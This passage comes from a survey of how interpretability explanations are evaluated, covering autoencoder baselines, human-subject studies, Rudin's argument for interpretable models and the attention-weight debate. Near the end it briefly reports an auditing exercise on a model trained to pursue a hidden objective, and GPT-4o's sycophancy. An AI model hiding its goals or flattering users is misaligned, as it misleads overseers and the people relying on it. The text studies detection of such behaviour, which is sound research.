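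The theorem concerns scores for inputs, while Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass the tests used for internal mechanisms. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation.

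One study found four ways in which explanations of a network were not unique. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit had several possible interpretations. In the reverse approach, which starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network, more than one algorithm passed the intervention tests, and one algorithm could match several parts of the activations.

Some of these findings are more troubling than others. If a network has a main component and a backup, a circuit with either one may reproduce the network's behaviour, and a larger circuit can include both. Two incompatible algorithms passing the same intervention tests is a worse problem, because the tests then give no reason to prefer the true one.

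The experiments don't establish how often this happens in large language models. A bigger network trained on richer data might rule out more candidates, but it also has far more components in which to find a match, and nobody could list all the candidates to check. As a possible response, Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria instead of one. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit illustrates how this can help, since it reproduced the model's behaviour and also correctly predicted mistakes on long lists.

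### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

DeYoung, Hooker and Mueller, with their colleagues, each compared their scores with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments to make the same comparison for the standard tests for sparse autoencoders.

The first used artificial activations, so the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover them. When the features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features (one recovered 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

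In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, though TopK's success shows that finding them is sometimes possible.

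The second experiment used real language models, whose true features nobody knows. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each autoencoder. In one, they fixed the direction of every feature at random. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random, and these weights largely determine when each feature is active. In the third, the directions started at random and could move only a limited distance. If the usual tests detect meaningful features, the fully trained autoencoders should score much higher on them than the restricted versions.

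| Test | Baseline with random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels predict when features are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a few features identify a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The gaps are small, and the baseline did slightly better on editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. It may still have found some, because a test that fails to separate good dictionaries from bad ones is not evidence against the good ones.

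The baselines are also only partly random, because each version still trains part of the autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens of text. In the third version, every direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction within this limit can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in the Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. High scores for this version may therefore partly reflect learned features. The versions with a fully fixed encoder or decoder are a cleaner comparison, because the fixed part is never trained.

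## Measuring usefulness

To measure an explanation's usefulness, a researcher compares how well someone does a task with and without it. The tests in the previous section compare an explanation with a model and don't require anyone to use the explanation.

The measured usefulness of an explanation depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Accuracy was 82 per cent for people working alone, 89 per cent for those who saw a model's recommendation and its confidence, and 88 per cent for those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation. People given explained recommendations were therefore 6 points more accurate than people working alone, but adding the explanations did not improve accuracy further.

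### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do the real task or part of it. For example, a researcher measures whether an explanation helps doctors catch more errors when they diagnose patients. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to know how much an explanation written by a person would have helped.

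In a *human-grounded* evaluation, lay people do a simplified task, which costs less and allows larger samples. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three such tasks:

- In *forced choice*, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In *forward simulation*, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output.
- In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and work out what change would produce a different output.

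In a *functionally grounded* evaluation, the researcher scores a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, without involving people. This makes sense only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the property matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed to collect that evidence in a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify young pneumonia patients. Patterns in the table could suggest which methods suit a new task, but each cell would require an expensive experiment.

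### Predicting a model's outputs

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict what a model will do with new cases, as they should be able to if they have learned how it works. It is popular because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

They can also succeed without learning anything about the model. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who sees it can read off the answer. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an experiment in which people predicted a model's output from explanations alone, and some kinds of explanation proved useful. But if the explanation of a film review highlights "dreadful", a reader can guess "negative" without knowing anything about the model. People can also guess the true label, which works well if the model is usually right.

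Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to block these shortcuts. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of models that labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative, or judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The forward test had four steps:

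1. The student studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions.
2. She predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. She studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. She predicted the same new cases again.

Students never saw explanations for the cases on which they had to predict the model's output. The model was wrong on half of those cases, so a student who always gave the true label would score only 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, students saw a case with the model's prediction and had to predict the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

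Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. The first was LIME, and the second was Anchor, which finds a rule under which the model's prediction will very probably stay the same. The third was a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of edits that reverse the prediction. The fourth was a prototype model, which compares each case with typical examples, and the fifth combined the other four. The table shows the change in the students' accuracy, in percentage points. The first two result columns group the responses by type of data, and the last two group the same responses by type of test.

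| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records and the prototype model on edited cases. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so neither result is secure. The students had also seen everything once before, which may have helped them a little. But the margins of error were mostly 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

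The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They gave the combined explanations for income records an average of 5.1, one of the highest scores, although these raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more likely to predict the model correctly when they rated an explanation higher. Forced choice also asks people which explanation they like, so it may be a poor guide to which one will help them.

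Results for images are no more encouraging. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* describes a study in which highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about the picture.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers now use a language model in place of human participants. In ConSim, a 2025 framework, a language model (the "simulator") is given examples of another model's predictions, with or without explanations, and has to predict more of them. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated ConSim's experiments, extended them to more kinds of explanation, and found two ways the scores can mislead.

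The simulator can ignore the explanations and do the original task itself. Poché and colleagues gave it only a description of the task and the names of the classes, and it still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Half of the test cases were ones that the explained model had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. If it matched all the correct predictions and a share $e$ of the errors, a score of 0.7 would require

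$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times e = 0.7, \qquad e = 0.4$$

So it must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of the model's errors without access to any of its predictions, presumably because the same cases are hard for both models.

Adding explanations changed few of the simulator's answers. In a test on short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" class with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", and another with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Both methods averaged 0.712. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions whose labels are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Three of the four simulators showed small gains, but the fourth, Llama 3.1, did not follow the pattern.

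ConSim tries to prevent shortcuts by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn what each class is. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They tested a made-up explanation that only named the predicted class, which told the simulator that "Class_0" meant "surgeon". It contained no information about how the model reached its predictions, yet it beat every real concept method. They recommend including this kind of baseline in any anonymised test, along with a larger share of the model's errors and more than one simulator.

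### Transparent models and their mistakes

People can predict a model's outputs well and still make poor decisions with them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of New York flats. The model had either two features or eight, and participants either saw the weight it gave each feature or saw a black box. For ordinary flats, every version gave the same prediction, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

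In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for a flat, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see inside the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because its estimates for ordinary flats were better than theirs.

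The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. People who could see that number corrected the price less than people with a black box did, even though the number could have helped them spot the problem. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

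The third experiment measured how much people changed their minds. Participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. If someone's first estimate was $u_1$, the model's prediction was $m$ and the revised estimate was $u_2$, the *weight of advice* is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and revises to $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, so the weight given to the advice is 0.25. The weight was about the same for the transparent two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing inside the model did not make people worse at correcting its mistakes.

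Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the flat, and that estimating the price beforehand had made them look at it properly. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who saw no warning, those with the clear model again corrected its price less. This difference largely disappeared among those who were warned, which fits the researchers' suspicion.

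These experiments tested lay people with one simple model, and a professional valuer might behave differently. The researchers themselves found the transparent model very useful. They could see that it overvalued bathrooms, so they knew what kind of flat it would get wrong.

### People and models working together

A doctor who gets advice from a model needs to know when to overrule it. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the model would have done better alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with the model's help, but the model was right 87 per cent of the time. An explanation that merely persuaded people to accept every recommendation would have looked helpful in that study.

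Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the model was about as accurate as people, and tested whether people and the model could do better together than either alone. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The model judged 84 per cent of the reviews correctly and answered 65 per cent of the logic questions correctly. For the reviews, participants earned their largest bonuses only if they beat the model, so they could not earn those bonuses by copying it.

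People and models did better together on all three tasks, with or without explanations. Explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the model's confidence, even when a person had written them, so the poor quality of automatic explanations can't be the whole reason.

When the model was right, explanations generally made people more accurate by encouraging them to agree with it. But explaining its answer made them less accurate when it was wrong about beer reviews or logic questions. The net effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If it is 84 per cent accurate on 50 reviews, 42 of its recommendations are right and 8 are wrong, so a gain of 1 percentage point in people's accuracy on the 42 cancels a loss of about 5 points on the 8. On the book reviews, explaining the model's answer helped people even when the answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people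 found these mistakes obvious and learned to rely on the model less.

Some participants saw explanations that changed with the model's confidence. When the model was confident, they saw only the words that supported its answer, and when it was less sure, they also saw the words that supported the alternative. This made them less likely to accept doubtful recommendations but not significantly more accurate, perhaps because suspecting that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. They still liked the help more. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the human-written version found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

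### Finding an unknown fault

Developers, by contrast, use explanations to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. The planted-cue tests in the previous section check whether an explanation ranks a known cue highly, but a developer with a real model doesn't know what the cue is or whether there is one.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder case. They trained models that verifiably relied on artificial cues added to the datasets, then tested explanations that score inputs, score concepts, or rank training examples. None was effective when the user did not know what to look for, and the methods did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A map of important pixels can highlight a tag in the corner of an X-ray, but a slight blur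 covers the whole background, so there is no obvious region to highlight.

Input scores also raised false alarms, suggesting that a model relied on a cue when it did not. A developer could waste weeks repairing a fault that doesn't exist. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this work with a measure that applies to every type of explanation, and reaches the more favourable conclusion that some methods may detect unknown cues. Experiments of this kind compare explanations of models that rely on a cue with explanations of models that don't. Developers usually have no version of their model that doesn't rely on the cue, so a difference that shows up in the experiment may be hard to notice in practice.

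### Tools for developers and auditors

For these users, the fair comparison is with what they would otherwise do, such as running the model on more test cases or changing the prompt. Sparse autoencoders have often done badly in such comparisons. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for *steering*, or changing a model's internal values so that its replies show a chosen concept. A good reply still answers the user's question and includes the concept. On this benchmark, even simple baselines steered models better than autoencoder features did.

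Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this result was partly unfair to autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering with them came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Some autoencoder features can therefore steer a model well, and much of the difficulty is in finding them. But their method needs supervision, and autoencoders are attractive partly because they find features without it. A developer who already has labelled examples of a concept could use them to train LoRA instead.

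Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similarly disappointing result in March 2025. When it tried to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations, ordinary linear probes worked better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, particularly for kinds of requests missing from the training data. The team then made autoencoder research a lower priority.

An auditing exercise that Anthropic ran in the same year had a more positive result. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using a mixture of autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches through its training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is good evidence that access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because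 the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights.

Outside such exercises, successes are harder to find. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field but says that it has not come close to making AI safer. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it with further training and a better system prompt, without analysing the model's internal mechanisms. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. He is more positive about other uses, and cites a 2013 study that used an attribution method to design a better image classifier.

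Many people who use explanation methods believe the methods help. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped significantly, and another 11 said moderately. These are only respondents' opinions of their own projects, and such opinions may be unreliable. Participants in the experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Bansal and colleagues valued explanations that did not measurably improve their performance.

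### When faithfulness and usefulness come apart

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant a loan. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision, in this case being ten years younger. The bank can confirm this by running the model again with the lower age, so the explanation is faithful, but the applicant cannot act on it. A regulator looking for age discrimination would find it very useful. To help the applicant, the bank would have to search only for changes she could make, such as paying off a debt.

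An explanation can also be accurate without helping people predict the model's output on a new input. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. Anchor explained the rating with the rule that the model rates sentences containing "bittersweet" as positive. Students then had to predict the rating of an edited sentence with "teary" in place of "bittersweet". The rule didn't help them, even if it was accurate, because it applied only to sentences that contained "bittersweet".

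In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible to its intended user. Neither quality guarantees the other, and they think each must reach some minimum level. They also say that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible. The asthma graph is a counterexample, because people understood it even though it was implausible, and its implausibility made it useful. Pinto and Paquette themselves describe a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model.

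Some researchers think an explanation doesn't have to be faithful, because an approximate one can give particular users enough understanding for a particular task. Whether this is right seems to depend on what the user is trying to do.

Suppose the bank's model is too complicated to describe, but a simple rule, "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income", agrees with it for 95 of every 100 applicants. Someone deciding whether to apply can use the rule to predict the decision and will usually be right, even if the model doesn't use debts. The rule is less useful to someone who has been refused and wants to change the outcome. If the model responds to something that often accompanies debt, such as missed payments, paying off the debt may not help. The rule is worse still for an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats older people unfairly, because the five applicants in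 every 100 for whom it differs from the model could all be old.

An unfaithful summary can help people predict a model's outputs if someone has checked it on similar cases. It becomes unreliable when people want to change an outcome or find exceptions, or when the applicants start to differ from those in the check. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights sensible words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong, would help as long as that pattern held. But users would learn from it only how far to trust each answer, and a confidence score can give them that without being presented as a reason.

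## Whether an interpretable model still needs explaining and testing

An explanation can misdescribe a model only if the two are separate things. For decisions about matters such as parole, credit and medical treatment, Rudin therefore wants people to stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read. Her argument has four steps:

1. If an explanation matched a black box completely, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the black box.
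2. If it doesn't match completely, it is wrong in some cases.
3. When the stakes are high, people shouldn't rely on explanations that may be wrong.
4. They don't have to, because an interpretable model of similar accuracy usually exists.

Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with a black box for 90 per cent of defendants is wrong for the other 10 per cent. If a judge can't tell which defendants those are, the judge can't rely on the explanation for any defendant.

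### Explanations that are partial but true

The dilemma in the first two steps holds for the kind of explanation Rudin has in mind, a second model that reproduces most of a black box's outputs. Her case is stronger there than she makes it. If a simple model gives the same yes-or-no answer as a black box in 90 of every 100 cases, both are right or both are wrong in those 90, so their accuracies differ by at most 10 percentage points. At 99 per cent agreement the gap is at most 1 point, and a court could use the simple model instead.

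Many explanations don't try to reproduce the model. For example, rerunning the pneumonia network with one patient's asthma entry changed correctly shows how that entry affects the patient's prediction, without copying the network. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, allow for such explanations by requiring an explanation to be consistent either with the model or with the particular property of the model's behaviour it explains.

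Rudin gives an example of a partial explanation that is completely true. A lender's model might contain hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. One rule could be "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". An applicant who meets that rule needs to see only that rule, because it leads to a refusal whatever else is in her credit history. The form of the model guarantees this, whereas someone would have to run tests to check a similar explanation of a neural network.

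Rudin's other complaints are that explanations of black boxes often leave out too much or don't help. In one of her examples, a network classifies a photograph of a dog, and the saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The map may correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. She also doubts that it is enough to tell a refused loan applicant about one change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant might be able to reverse it by either cutting her debt or finding a better-paid job, and the lender doesn't know which would be easier for her. If she could see the whole model, she could look for the change that suits her best. That is an advantage of interpretable models, but it doesn't make the lender's explanation false.

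### Approximate explanations in science

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that explanations can be acceptable even if they are only approximately true, at least in scientific research. Scientists routinely learn from models that simplify the world, and Oh thinks they can learn from simplified accounts of a neural network in the same way. Oh's condition, called *bounded factivity*, is that researchers must say where the simplification holds and test what follows from it.

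Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue by Klein and colleagues, who used explanation methods on networks that detect type 2 diabetes. Research on the disease has focused on beta cells, which produce insulin. The explanations suggested that the best network relied instead on two other cell types and on nerve structures. The researchers turned patterns like these into measurements, such as the distance between fat cells and the islets that contain the hormone-producing cells. They tested the measurements with statistical models that adjusted for age, sex and body mass, and found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

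That finding would stand even if the explanations had misdescribed the network, because the researchers checked it on the tissue. The study is therefore good evidence that explanations can suggest hypotheses worth testing, but weak evidence that they are faithful to the network. It is also the only case Oh examines, and Oh admits to offering no measure of how much inaccuracy is acceptable. A judge can't run a follow-up study before sentencing someone, so this defence does little to weaken Rudin's argument about high-stakes decisions.

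Oh also argues that an interpretable model approximates the world just as an explanation approximates a model, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. But people who use an explained black box depend on both approximations. They can check the model's predictions against real outcomes, but this doesn't show whether the explanation is true.

### How much error is acceptable

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so they would accept an explanation that sometimes fails if it is faithful enough for its purpose. This seems the better principle, because courts and hospitals already rely on predictions that are sometimes wrong, including those of interpretable models. The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm the errors do and whether anyone can spot them.

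In practice, though, Rudin's caution is reasonable, because the faithfulness tests described earlier rarely give a judge an error rate for the specific explanation she has been given.

Rudin also has reasons to prefer simple models that have nothing to do with false explanations. Courts in the United States use a proprietary system called COMPAS to predict re-arrest, and it needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people enter each one wrongly 1 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one mistake is

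$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

COMPAS also doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to. If the model were short enough to fit on a page, they could see the omission immediately.

### The Rashomon set

Most of the weight of the argument rests on the claim that an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists. Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

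- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine-learning model. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well.

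She explains such results with the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

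Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of models, $\hat{L}$ is a model's average error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the best model in the family, and $\theta$ is the extra error the user will tolerate. If the best model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and $\theta$ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model in the family with an error of 21 per cent or less.

Rudin argues that a finite dataset seldom singles out one model. If many different models fit it almost equally well, forming a large "Rashomon set", at least one is probably simple enough to read. This is not guaranteed, because even a million models could all be unreadable. Semenova and colleagues prove that a simple, accurate model exists only under extra assumptions, roughly that simple functions can closely imitate the complicated ones in the family. As a quick check, they suggest comparing several standard algorithms on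 the dataset. If these perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

Semenova and colleagues also ran experiments on 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. They estimated the *Rashomon ratio*, the share of models in a family that belong to the Rashomon set. As they allowed more complexity, the error of the best model fell at first, while the ratio grew or stayed about the same. Beyond some point, more complexity hardly reduced the error, and the ratio fell. This happened on all 52 datasets. But we can't conclude from comparing shallow trees with deep ones that a tree would match a neural network on photographs.

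Noise helps explain why simple models do so well on tables. For example, whether a released prisoner is re-arrested depends partly on unrecorded events, and no model can predict that part. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports proofs that, in specific cases, noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) claims more broadly that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tables with noisy outcomes.

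Interpretable models sometimes perform worse than black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of the best black box on five datasets and trailed it by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The paper promotes its own interpretable network, and Rudin warns that researchers often put less effort into tuning rival methods than their own. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which choosing a readable model reduced accuracy only slightly.

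Even when a good readable model exists, it can be hard to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that methods that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that the search is hard and needs people who know the subject, but she thinks the effort is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a courtroom. On the Broward County data, the algorithm behind the three-rule list took under a minute to find the best possible list, by its own measure of error and length.

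Rudin proposes two laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, weaker law would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Even the weaker law would be valuable, because people would have to measure the accuracy of interpretable methods in each case instead of relying on a general argument about Rashomon sets.

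A large Rashomon set also makes it unclear which of many good models people should interpret. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) recounts that Breiman saw this as a problem of ambiguity. Two rule lists can be equally accurate but use different features and disagree about a particular defendant. Rudin sees having many good models as an advantage because experts can choose the list that makes most sense to them, but their choice could also determine whether that defendant is released.

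### Language models

Rudin's strongest claims about accuracy concerned tabular data with meaningful features. She also thought that image models could be partly interpretable without losing accuracy, and reported that prototype networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. She had never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she allowed that one might exist.

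The argument is harder to apply to language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but they say that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. The developers of Steerling-8B, the language model with built-in concept layers, would dispute the claim about language models.

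If no interpretable model is about as accurate as the black box, the rest of Rudin's argument doesn't provide a replacement. People must then choose between the black box with imperfect explanations, a less accurate interpretable model, and no model. They could reasonably accept the imperfect explanations for drafting routine letters but use no model for parole decisions in court.

### The dispute over attention weights

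Rudin says that interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. This is clearly true of the three-rule list, because the rules are the whole computation, but much less obvious for a neural network with only one readable part. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that researchers must verify with the same tests they would apply to a post-hoc explanation.

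Jacovi and Goldberg's example is *attention*. In the text classifiers at issue, an LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a list of numbers $h_t$ for each word. An attention layer then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$. The weights add up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted average

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

If "waste" has most of the attention weight in a negative film review, it is natural to conclude that the word made the network classify the review as negative. For this reason, many researchers presented attention weights as explanations.

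Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that conclusion in two ways. They first compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradient, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.37 for film reviews, so the two rankings put about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For messages about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1. Rankings based on deleting one word at a time gave similar results. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simpler component that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

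They then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found such weights. In one negative review, they could shift the attention from "waste" to "was" and get practically the same prediction. An exception was hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes. A few words in these notes provide strong evidence, and moving the attention away from them changed the prediction.

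Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM is responsible, because it mixes information from the whole text into the numbers for each word. An extreme case shows how this could make the weights irrelevant. The network scores the average $h_\alpha$ with a list of weights $\theta$. If the mixing has given every word the same score $\theta \cdot h_t = c$, then

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t) = c\sum_t \alpha_t = c$$

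The output is $c$ wherever the attention goes, so a map of the attention explains nothing.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the low correlations convincing but rejected the second experiment, in which Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. A real network computes these weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network, and nobody had shown that any trained network would produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation.

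In their own experiments, they first checked whether attention mattered at all by forcing the network to give every word the same weight. On two news datasets, its F1 score fell by less than 0.01. They dropped those datasets, since the weights can hardly explain predictions that don't need them.

For the remaining four, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. Its loss for each text was

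$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the adversary's prediction $\hat{y}_a$ is from the original's prediction $\hat{y}_b$. The second rewards the adversary for moving its attention $\alpha_a$ away from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward.

They also tested whether each network's attention picked out informative words. To do this, they trained a simple "guided" network that processes each word separately and must combine them using weights copied from another network. The table gives F1 scores, with $\lambda = 0.001$ for the adversary.

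| Task | Original network | Adversary | Guided by equal weights | Guided by original's attention | Guided by adversary's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

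On full film reviews, the adversary was as accurate as the original network, even though their attention weights differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.693. But the adversary's weights were worse guides than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original networks had learned something meaningful about which words matter. They also accept that anyone who wants the one true account of a prediction should hesitate to use attention.

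The guided network shows which words are useful for the task, but the original network may have relied on others. Critics found the same weakness in the remove-and-retrain test. The adversary proves that a network can predict well with an attention layer that highlights unhelpful words. The original network's attention isn't necessarily misleading, since the adversary is a different network and two equally accurate networks can work in different ways. But because the design offers no guarantee, researchers have to test the attention of each network they train.

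Later work has not settled the matter. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and studies the question mathematically. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed repairs, such as making attention sparse. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who instead asked why anyone needs faithful attention when other methods already score the inputs.

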